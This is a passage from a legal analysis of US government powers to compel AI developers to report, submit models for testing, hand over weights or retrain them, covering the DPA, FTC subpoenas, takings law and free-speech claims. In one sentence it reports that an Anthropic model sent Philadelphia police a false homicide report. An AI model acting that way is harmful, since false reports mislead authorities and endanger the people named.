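The DPA also lets the president demand information, a power separate from his Title I power to compel supply. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4555, he may require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". He decides what information is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act.

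Before an inquiry can begin, someone with proper authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already holds adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal judge to order it to testify or produce documents. Wilful refusal is also a crime with the same maximum penalty as under Title I. When a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it gave them unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

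In October 2023 President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, which covered companies that were developing, or planning to develop, powerful general-purpose AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, these companies had to report continually on how they trained and secured the models and on who held the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not let officials run tests themselves.

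The Commerce Department sent selected companies a survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, as described in Bullock's (2024) *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a company planning a sufficiently large training run within six months would have had to report to the department every quarter. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The rule listed some topics, such as red-team results and the protection of weights, but left officials free to ask about others. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

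Critics called the whole scheme unlawful. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that it went beyond the Act's text and history because AI reporting had little to do with defence production. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, said the government should not use an emergency law in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to the defence industry. The department had mostly used section 4555 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had complained that even these surveys intruded on business owners in peacetime.

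Bullock thinks these arguments are stronger as policy than as law. The Act defines national defence to include the protection of critical infrastructure, and nothing in it limits surveys to a single occasion. He quotes Baker, the former judge, as saying that section 4555 is "clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". *Morton Salt* supports him on the point about novelty. The major questions doctrine counts against his view, but only weakly, because the proposed rule would have required companies to do little more than answer questions.

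The rule's open-ended questions were its weakest part. Congress told presidents to define the scope of an inquiry before using the power. A questionnaire that officials can extend to any topic, every quarter and indefinitely, does not fit that condition well. No judge considered this because no developer sued. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI asked the department to request only standardised information relevant to national security.

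A new president could revive the scheme while the DPA remains in force. Government lawyers might try to keep demanding reports after it lapses, because section 4555 entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A developer would reply that the Act's expiry clause also covers section 4555, and that officials without supply powers would have very little to administer.

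The reform bill pending in the House would raise the maximum fine for refusing to give information from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would also bar the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, which might prevent officials from obtaining users' conversations with a model. Even the higher fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the threat of contempt of court would be a stronger deterrent.

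### The Federal Trade Commission's demands in 2026

The largest compulsory demand for AI developers' records in 2026 came from the FTC and was unrelated to defence. On 30 September, the Commission announced that it was investigating harm to consumers from AI. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that a senior official had told Reuters the inquiry covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents with their AI agents. In one of those incidents, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

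On 14 October the Commission sent each company a civil investigative demand, a subpoena that can also require written answers and testimony. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the Commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned investors in its filing to go public that the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change the design of its models. By early November the Commission had accused neither company of breaking the law.

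The Commission relied on its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which it has used against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A developer could object that its models had mostly harmed other organisations, often during internal tests, and that no consumer was deceived or hurt. That might be a good defence in a later lawsuit, but it is a poor reason to withhold documents, because judges enforce subpoenas unless the agency plainly lacks authority and rarely decide at that stage whether the law covers the conduct. The Commission also has an obvious legal theory to support its request for marketing materials, since a company that advertised its models as safe while keeping quiet about incidents may have misled its customers.

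A developer has more room to contest a demand's breadth. It can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the Commission refuses, only a federal judge can force the company to comply. This procedure already gives companies the review that *Patel* requires. In practice, lawyers on both sides negotiate which files to search and by when. A company that refused outright would have to explain its refusal to customers and investors, and that pressure helps the Commission as much as any penalty.

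The Commission had already questioned AI companies under a different power, section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without suspecting wrongdoing. In January 2024 it announced orders giving Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to answer questions about their investments and partnerships. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, quoted the chair's concern that the big companies might gain "undue influence" over the startups. The salt producers had also faced orders under this section, and the Court let the Commission use their answers to check for violations, so a developer has reason to answer a study as carefully as an investigation.

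Some demands have no such statute behind them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a task force that Trump created. Infobae reports that the task force ordered every AI company to report safety incidents immediately. A president cannot give a task force subpoena power by creating it. A company that ignored the task force would break no law unless an agency with its own authority issued the same order.

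Legislatures can instead require every large developer to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the biggest ones publish how they manage catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Such a duty avoids most objections to a targeted demand. Companies know in advance what to record, no official has to justify picking one of them, and in *Patel* the Court left the hotels' duty to keep records untouched. The remaining constitutional objections mostly concern speech, because the law makes companies publish statements.

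General duties are less useful when investigators have questions that the rules did not anticipate. A rule that requires a report within 15 days of an incident will not produce the engineers' messages from the night before, so investigators need a subpoena to get them.

### Making a company build something

A subpoena requires a company to collect and hand over material it already has, whereas an order to write new software or train a new model requires its engineers to do new work for the government. US prosecutors sought such orders against Apple in 2015 and 2016.

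They relied on the All Writs Act, part of a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers. In United States v. New York Telephone Co. (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI install a device that recorded the numbers dialled from two telephones. The Court considered the company's connection to the matter, the burden on it and the FBI's need for its help. Suspects were using the company's lines for illegal gambling. The company used such devices itself and would be paid for its help, and the FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance.

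The best-known Apple case followed the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which a couple killed 14 people. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not its passcode, and feared that ten wrong guesses would erase the data. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help, if necessary by writing a version of its operating system that removed the limit on guesses. Apple asked her to withdraw the order, arguing that Congress had never authorised such an order and that forcing it to write code would compel speech. It estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. It then did so and dropped the case.

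On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused prosecutors' request to make Apple extract data from a drug dealer's iPhone. Apple could have extracted the data from that older model without writing new software, and it had helped in about 70 earlier cases. Orenstein wrote that the government was asking him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In 1994 Congress had required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, but it had not put a similar duty on companies like Apple. Orenstein also found that Apple had no close connection to the dealer's crime and that the order would burden it unreasonably. The government appealed, then withdrew in April after someone gave it the passcode.

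No appeal court ruled in either case, so neither is binding precedent. The Brooklyn decision is still relevant to AI developers, because Orenstein wanted to see a law requiring Apple's help even though Apple could help and had done so before. A developer facing a DPA order could cite Orenstein's caution, but not his main reason for it. As Rozenshtein points out, the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the courts' procedures, while the DPA does more than that.

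The government could not use the All Writs Act to require tests of every new model, because there would be no court case for the order to assist. The Act could help in the investigation of a particular crime. Suppose police had a warrant for a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, and the developer stored them in a form that only its engineers could read. A judge could probably order the engineers to decode the files, since the developer's own service held the evidence and the work would be routine. An order to retrain the model to draw confessions out of suspects would fail because it would burden the developer too heavily and no law would authorise it.

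### The testing order

The testing order provides 30 days of access to "each new model". It resembles a search because officials learn things the company has kept private, and a subpoena because the company supplies the access. Some kinds of testing would also make the company's engineers work for the government. Which category fits best depends on what the testers receive.

| What the testers receive | Closest category | Developer's best objection |
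|---|---|---|
| A released model, through an ordinary account | None, because the agency is a customer | Its terms of service |
| An unreleased model, through the developer's servers | Subpoena | No statute clearly requires it |
| A version without refusals that the developer already has | Subpoena, with more sensitive contents | Security, and the breadth of the demand |
| Weights and internal signals, on the developer's premises | Search | Officials need a warrant or prior review |
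| A version or tool that the developer must build for them | Compelled work | Only a clear statute could require it |

Officials who buy access like anyone else do not search anything, just as a detective who buys a magazine in a shop does not search the shop. But an order to open an unreleased model to testers has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. In the hotel case, the appeals court reasoned that guest records were the hotel's private property and that the hotel could keep others from prying into them, and a developer has at least as strong a claim to a model that no customer has seen. Because the testers never enter the building and the developer can object beforehand, a judge would probably apply the rules for subpoenas.

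Under the *Morton Salt* test, an agency could easily show relevance if it tested for hacking or weapons skills. Its demand would also be definite enough if it specified which models were covered and how much testers could use them. "Each new model" is a poor definition because developers produce many versions in training and most never leave the company, but an agency could fix that by setting a threshold.

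The main obstacle to ordering companies to open their models is a lack of legal authority. Ball and Frazier looked for a law that lets the president make companies submit models for vetting and did not find one. They quickly dismiss emergency economic powers and the Communications Act of 1934, and they regard the DPA's information power as a minor provision that helps officials administer the rest of the Act. Section 6(b) lets the FTC require reports and written answers, and its investigators may examine and copy documents, but neither power extends to operating a model for thirty days.

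The government's best argument rests on the word "property" in section 4555. A model is the developer's property, and an inspector who may look at a machine can plausibly ask to see it running. Ball and Frazier mention that officials may inspect a company's properties, but they do not fully address this reading. The argument might succeed for a short demonstration, but it is harder to extend to a month of experiments in which testers send thousands of requests and create information that did not exist before. Congress has used plainer words when it wanted inspectors to run tests. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets them sample a factory's emissions as well as read its records.

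Section 4555 also applies only when the government lacks adequate data. The leading developers already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. A developer that took part could argue that the government already had adequate data, so refusing the voluntary scheme would weaken a company's case against a compulsory one.

The information power also gives officials no evident right to delay a model's release while they inspect it. Congress has imposed waiting periods elsewhere. Under a 1976 law, companies planning large mergers must notify the government and usually wait 30 days while officials study the deal. The testing order would need similar authority, because otherwise a developer could give the testers access and release the model the same day, which would defeat the purpose of testing first.

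The objection to compelled work is weak against the order as written. Engineers would open accounts, raise limits on requests and answer questions, much as they do for a large customer. The objection would be stronger if the agency wanted to fine-tune the model or asked the company to create a version that does not refuse requests. An agency with a narrow legal power might therefore be limited to shallow tests, which can understate what the model can do.

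A developer that received the order today should send the agency its objections, offer its existing test results and ask a court to rule before any penalty falls due. It would probably win, because no statute authorises the order. But Congress could fix this with a short law that named the agency, defined the models, set the 30-day period and allowed a hearing. A developer would then have little basis for a Fourth Amendment challenge. Until Congress acts, officials can get test reports with an ordinary subpoena, and can test an unreleased model themselves if its developer consents. Consent makes a search lawful only if it is voluntary, so a company that agreed under threat of export controls could later argue that its consent was invalid.

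## Property rights in model weights and trade secrets

A clear statute would cure most defects in a demand for access, but Congress could not exempt the government from the Fifth Amendment's duty to pay for property it takes. That duty matters most for an order to hand over model weights, because a copy of the weights contains most of what the developer spent its money to create. Whether the government would owe anything depends first on how a judge classifies its actions.

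### Seizing property and regulating it

Under American law, a government that acquires property must compensate the owner, even if it has a good reason and the owner has plenty left. If it only limits what the owner may do with the property, courts weigh the circumstances, and the owner usually loses.

In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal requirement for raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking. The requirement, meant to support prices, covered 47% of the crop in the 2002–03 season. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to comply and faced a bill of nearly $700,000 for the raisins' value and a penalty. The government argued that it owed less protection to goods than to land, and that the growers kept a claim to any profits from the reserve. The Court rejected both arguments,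 which helps a developer, since its weights are not land either and it would also keep some interest in them.

Requiring an owner to give others access to property can be a taking. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), six justices held that this was a taking because it appropriated the growers' right to keep people out, even though the farms kept operating. The Court made exceptions, including one for inspections that the government reasonably requires in return for a permit. A developer could cite Cedar Point against the testing order, but testers who log in remotely do not enter its land, and a judge would probably see a 30-day safety test as closer to an inspection than to a union's standing right of entry.

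The test for whether a regulation takes property comes from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could still run the station at a profit. Courts applying the case consider the economic impact of the government's action, how far the action interfered with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and the character of the action, meaning roughly how much it resembles a seizure.

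A developer under a release-stop order would have to win its takings claim on these factors, because the government acquires nothing. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, and in 2002 the Court refused to treat even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. A permanent ban would give the developer a better case, but in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) the Court remarked that owners of goods for sale, unlike landowners, ought to know that a new rule may make their goods worthless.

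### Pesticide data and promises of secrecy

Closed weights are valuable mainly because they are secret, and developers have little other legal protection for them. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only specific inventions, while most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, as long as the owner takes care to keep it secret.

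The leading case on whether the government must pay for trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's application and publish much of the data it held. The Court ruled that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, then looked at what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch of data.

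| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use or publish the data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would not publish designated trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | A taking if the agency broke that promise and arbitration did not cover the loss |
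| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could use the data for rivals after set periods, and publish much of it | No taking |

Monsanto could claim only for the data from 1972 to 1978, because Congress had expressly promised confidentiality only for that period. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earlier data. The Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal statute, already punished officials who disclosed companies' secrets without authority, and she thought it gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the later promise did. Her argument is stronger, but the majority's rule is binding. A developer that shares a model with a government tester should therefore get a specific written promise that covers the agency's own use of the model as well as disclosure, because the Trade Secrets Act does not stop an agency from using a secret internally.

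Musser suggests that a law requiring developers to submit information in return for a licence could omit any promise of secrecy. Some scholars think this would defeat any later claim, while others think it would force companies to give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection from Monsanto. It said that Monsanto's submissions were voluntary, since the company chose to sell pesticides in the United States, and that the conditions need only be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

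In Horne, the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins. It said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the grower gives up a constitutional right, and that a case about dangerous pesticides was hardly relevant to a healthy snack. Lawyers would argue over whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. A model that can break into corporate networks looks more like a pesticide, and Congress could probably require its developer to submit safety data as a condition of sale. Requiring the developer to give the military a copy of the weights as well would be much harder to defend, because the copy has little to do with whether the model is safe to sell.

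A developer also cannot claim a taking for every loss that follows disclosure. If the government publishes data showing that a product is harmful and sales fall, the owner has lost customers rather than a competitive advantage, and the Court said in a footnote that this cannot be a taking. An agency that published its own test results on a dangerous model could rely on that footnote, provided the results did not also reveal to rivals how to build the model.

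### Tobacco recipes, drug prices and training data

Monsanto had received a licence to sell in exchange for its data, but Massachusetts offered tobacco companies no such bargain when it required them to list the ingredients of each brand for state officials. The officials could publish the lists if they thought this might improve public health. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck the requirement down. Musser describes the case as the only one in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

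The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a secret completely and so is an automatic taking. The other thought that the automatic rule for total losses applies only to land, but that the state still lost under Penn Central. He wrote that a state that wanted to destroy valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". Because the majority split on the reasoning, lawyers can cite the case for its result but not for a settled rule.

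The first AI case of this kind concerns California's AB 2013, which has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether the developer cleaned or processed it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and published a deliberately sparse summary the next day. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks officials would probably use California's general unfair competition law to enforce it.

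xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continued. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that forced publication is an automatic taking under Cedar Point, because the right to exclude others is the whole substance of a trade secret. They added that the company would win under Penn Central too. It had begun investing in its datasets in early 2023, before California's legislature considered the bill, and had every reason to expect that state and federal law would go on protecting them.

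Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 without deciding whether publication can be a taking. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret but found xAI's account too general. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not said that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. A company in this position must describe its secret precisely enough to prove that it has one, though courts can let it do so in sealed filings. A developer fighting the weights order would not have this problem, because its weights are undoubtedly unique and it can prove that they are secret by showing how it guards them.

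xAI also claimed that the law compels it to speak. The judge decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they may use. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his reasoning. California then had to show only that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, but an injunction requires more than that. He rejected a third claim, that the law is too vague, as premature.

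Both claims are harder to make after *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which is hearing xAI's appeal. The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices and lets officials publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The court held that the reports were commercial speech. It also reversed a trial judge who had found a taking, partly because it thought that drug companies could not reasonably expect the state to keep their trade secrets confidential. Oregon had not actually published any trade secret, as the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation points out, so the companies were challenging the law itself rather than a specific disclosure, and that kind of challenge is the hardest to win.

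PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' association, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argues that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would leave companies in highly regulated industries with no reasonable expectation that their secrets are safe, and so with no takings claims. In June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the ruling stands, AI developers benefit for now from the lack of detailed federal regulation, but each new licensing or reporting law would weaken their position, even if it did not mention trade secrets.

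A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the challenge and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 on catastrophic risks and similar laws in Illinois and New York. A ruling for xAI on property grounds would probably threaten fewer of them. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the lawsuit can continue whatever the panel decides.

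### When the company keeps its own copy

The Court in *Monsanto* rejected a version of the argument that the government's lawyers would make for the weights order. They would say that the developer loses no property because it keeps a working model. Monsanto could still develop and market products with its data after EPA used it, but the Court called this "irrelevant", because the value of a trade secret lies in having it when others do not. The owner therefore loses the property once others may use the secret.

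That passage was about competitors, and an agency that keeps the weights on a secure machine gives competitors nothing. Justice O'Connor made a similar point when she urged the Court to consider publication and internal agency use separately. The developer's loss therefore depends largely on what officials do with their copy. If they pass it to a defence contractor that builds its own models, the developer loses its advantage over a rival, as Monsanto feared. If the agency runs the model for work it would otherwise have paid for, no competitor gains, but the developer loses a sale. If the agency only tests its copy and then deletes it, the developer loses very little.

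A judge might find a taking and still award nothing if the developer lost no money. In Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington (2003), the Supreme Court considered a state programme that collected the interest on small sums that lawyers held for clients and spent it on legal aid. The sums were too small to have earned any client interest after costs. The Court assumed that the state had taken the clients' property but held that it owed them nothing, because they had lost nothing.

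Courts have not settled whether a compelled copy would be an automatic taking, as in Horne, or would be assessed under Penn Central. Musser thinks that the automatic rules, apart from the one for a total loss, are largely irrelevant to trade secrets, and the Supreme Court has not decided another trade secret takings case since 1984. The automatic rule fits the weights order better than it fits California's summaries, because the government would acquire the weights themselves and use them. Under Penn Central, that acquisition and use would also count strongly in the developer's favour when a judge considers the character of the government's action. If the agency used the model for its ordinary work, the developer would probably establish a taking on either approach, and the main dispute would be about the amount of compensation.

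### Patents and copyrights

The federal government already uses some private inventions without permission and pays for them later. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent owner cannot stop the government from using its invention. The owner can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government with the government's authorisation or consent. Congress passed the first version in 1910, extended it to contractors during the First World War and added copyright in 1960.

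Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, if a Pentagon contractor copied a developer's patented training method for a military project, the developer could get money but not an injunction. The same applies to copyrighted software, such as the human-written code that runs a model. But section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, and the weights are protected as trade secrets. It also gives officials no power to obtain anything. A patent is a public document, so the government can read it and build the invention without the owner's help, but it cannot use a secret file until someone hands it over.

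A developer would have to sue for a taking of its weights, usually under the Tucker Act, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear constitutional claims for money. The main federal trade secret statute would not help, because it does not apply to otherwise lawful government activity. Takings claims work better for trade secrets than for patents. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that owners whose patents the government infringes have no constitutional claim. In 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as public franchises, but said it was not deciding whether the Takings Clause protects them.

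### Money instead of an injunction

A developer that expects a taking would rather stop it, but courts usually offer only compensation. In the pesticide case, the trial judge barred EPA from using Monsanto's data, and the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the injunction. The Fifth Amendment does not require the government to pay in advance, and a company that can sue for compensation afterwards cannot get an injunction against a taking that is "duly authorized by law".

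That last condition helps a developer facing the weights order today. No current statute clearly lets officials requisition weights, so the company could ask a judge to block the order as unauthorised. The steel companies did this in 1952, and Justice Black noted that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure. If Congress passed a requisition statute, the developer would have to hand over the copy and sue for its value. If a judge decided that an existing law authorised the order, the company would have to seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, where it would need to argue that the order it had just challenged as illegal was a lawful taking.

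States have no Tucker Act, so outcomes in suits against them vary. The Boston court blocked the Massachusetts law partly because tobacco companies had no way to obtain compensation. A state can avoid that problem by letting owners sue for compensation in its own courts, through what are called inverse condemnation suits. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that Judge Bernal pointed to such suits as a remedy for any future taking by California. But in 2023 another federal appeals court let drug companies seek an injunction against a Minnesota scheme that made them give away insulin, because otherwise they would have had to sue again for each batch. The same reasoning might help a developer whose state required a new disclosure with every model.

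Officials might also argue that an emergency excuses them from paying. In United States v. Caltex (1952), the Army had blown up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese troops approached, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for them. However, the government had already paid for the fuel and vehicles its forces used or destroyed. An agency could rely on Caltex if it wiped a developer's servers to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but the case would be much less helpful if the agency copied the model to use it.

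### Pricing the weights order

Suppose Congress has authorised the weights order, and an agency copies a developer's best model, runs it on its own machines for a year and then deletes the copy. For a temporary taking, courts normally award the rent the owner could have charged, and the closest equivalent here is a licence fee.

The main precedent is Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States (1949). The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The government agreed that it owed rent and money for damage to the machinery beyond ordinary wear. A closely divided Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for any loss in the value of the company's customer base, if a buyer of the business would have paid for that value. An owner whose land the government takes permanently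 can move the business elsewhere, but the laundry had to wait to get its building back.

Judges would have few licences to compare, because leading developers rarely license their best weights, and the exceptions come with other terms, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The Defense Department buys rights in AI systems, and Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes a 2025 guide on how its officials should negotiate for them. Those licences let the department use, repair and upgrade a system, and their prices would be some evidence of what a willing developer charges.

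The calculation might start from a lost sale. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency would have paid $60 million for a year of ordinary access and the developer would have spent $20 million of it on running the model. The order then costs the developer $40 million in profit. A developer that licensed its weights would also charge for the risk of a leak. If a leak would cost it $3 billion in lost profits, and the chance of one from the agency's machines during the year is 2%, that risk is worth $60 million, which brings the fair fee to $100 million.

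| Chance that the agency's copy leaks within the year | Price of that risk | Licence fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 million | $70 million |
| 2% | $60 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $300 million | $340 million |

The fee depends far more on the agency's security than on the lost sale, and the agency holds most of the evidence of that. Government lawyers would call the risk speculative and offer $40 million. The developer would reply that the price has to include whatever a real buyer and seller would have bargained over, and no seller would ignore a possible loss of $3 billion.

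Courts have long held that compensation depends on what the owner lost, so the fee stays the same even if the model saves the agency $500 million. A company might refuse on moral grounds to license its model for surveillance at any price, but a court would probably not raise the fee for that reason. In Kimball, the justices declined to compensate an owner for personal attachment to its property, and a court would probably treat a moral objection the same way.

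The developer might also lose customers who dislike an American agency holding the weights, even though the weights contain no record of their conversations with the model. It would have trouble recovering this loss because courts rarely compensate owners for lost goodwill. The laundry in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) succeeded because the Army had taken its whole plant and left it unable to trade. A developer that kept selling would have a weaker claim, closer to that of a shop that loses customers after the government rents the building next door.

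Suppose the copy leaks after a month and the developer loses the full $3 billion. If the court had awarded $100 million, the government would say that the fee already included the risk of a leak, as an insurance premium does, which is fair only if the court did price that risk. A developer that received $40 million has a good argument that it deserves more, because the government cannot give back a secret that others now hold. The developer could compare the leak to the laundry's damaged machinery.

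The government could also argue that a foreign spy, not the agency, caused the loss. In takings cases, federal judges ask whether an injury was the direct, natural or probable result of an authorised government activity. Theft of weights that rival states want may be foreseeable, but a judge could easily attribute it to the agency's carelessness instead. The developer would then need to sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act excludes many claims based on officials' policy choices, and decisions about how much security to buy may well be among them.

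Congress could avoid this argument by requiring by statute that the government pay for any leak from its copy. A $40 million fee would then be reasonable, and the agency would have a strong financial reason to protect the file. Without such a clause, a developer should insist on a high fee at the start. It should also make small, harmless changes to the weights in the government's copy before handing it over, because otherwise it may be unable to prove which copy leaked.

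## Free speech and compelled changes to a model

A company that proves an order violates its free speech can stop it, even if a clear statute authorises the order. Proving a taking usually gets the company compensation but doesn't release it from complying. Developers therefore have good reason to argue that training a model is expression. They argue that computer code can be speech, that deciding what a model will output is editorial work like a newspaper's, and that an order to change those decisions therefore forces the company to speak against its will. Critics dispute each step, and no court has ruled on an order to retrain a model.

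### Code as speech

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting such software online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the licence rule violated the First Amendment, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read. The opinion is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

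Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges deciding how far the government may regulate code should also consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

Weights are a harder case, since no engineer reads a file of weights to learn another engineer's ideas. A developer could reply that the First Amendment protects films even though nobody reads the raw data of a digital film. But a film file reproduces a finished work, while weights produce text that nobody has written yet. The encryption cases are most useful to a company that wants to publish its weights or training software. To challenge the retraining order, a developer would do better to rely on its choices about how the model behaves.

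### Training as editing

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But five justices also explained why Texas probably could not enforce its law against the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. They reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects, ranks and labels other people's posts, as a newspaper does when it chooses opinion pieces. The majority held that Texas's wish for a better balance of views on the platforms was not a valid reason to interfere.

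Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets training objectives and decides what the model should refuse. He is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of online speech. He points to the scandal over Google's image generator, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google because they understood that the company could make the system draw something else.

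The *Moody* reasoning fits a model's refusals better than the rest of its behaviour. The majority held that a platform makes an editorial choice when it carries almost everything and bans a few kinds of post, just as it would if it accepted only a few kinds. It relied on a 1995 case about a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston, whose organisers let almost everyone march but turned away a gay and lesbian group. A general-purpose model likewise discusses nearly anything apart from a short list of subjects, and the developer should not lose its right to keep that list because the model discusses so much else.

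The main objection to a free speech claim is that people may have little to do with what an AI system decides. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to decide what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, noted that even programmers often cannot explain an AI system's decisions, and he doubted that such decisions are as expressive as an editor's.

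In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a case about a California law on personalised feeds for children, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editorial directions. On that reasoning, a refusal that staff have described in writing would have a strong claim to be expression. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to check its answers against written principles that the company calls a constitution. Claude's advice on mending a bicycle would have a much weaker claim.

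Barthold rejects the search for human choice, noting that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land. He thinks any human choice in the process is enough if the end product is expressive. A judge would still have to decide which products are expressive, and one model can be several products. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that generally wants strong protection for AI output, accepts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that a model may get different protection when it acts as a search engine, a companion or an agent. A model has a good claim to protection when it writes essays about policing but a poor one when it sorts phone records to pick out suspects, and many military uses are closer to sorting records.

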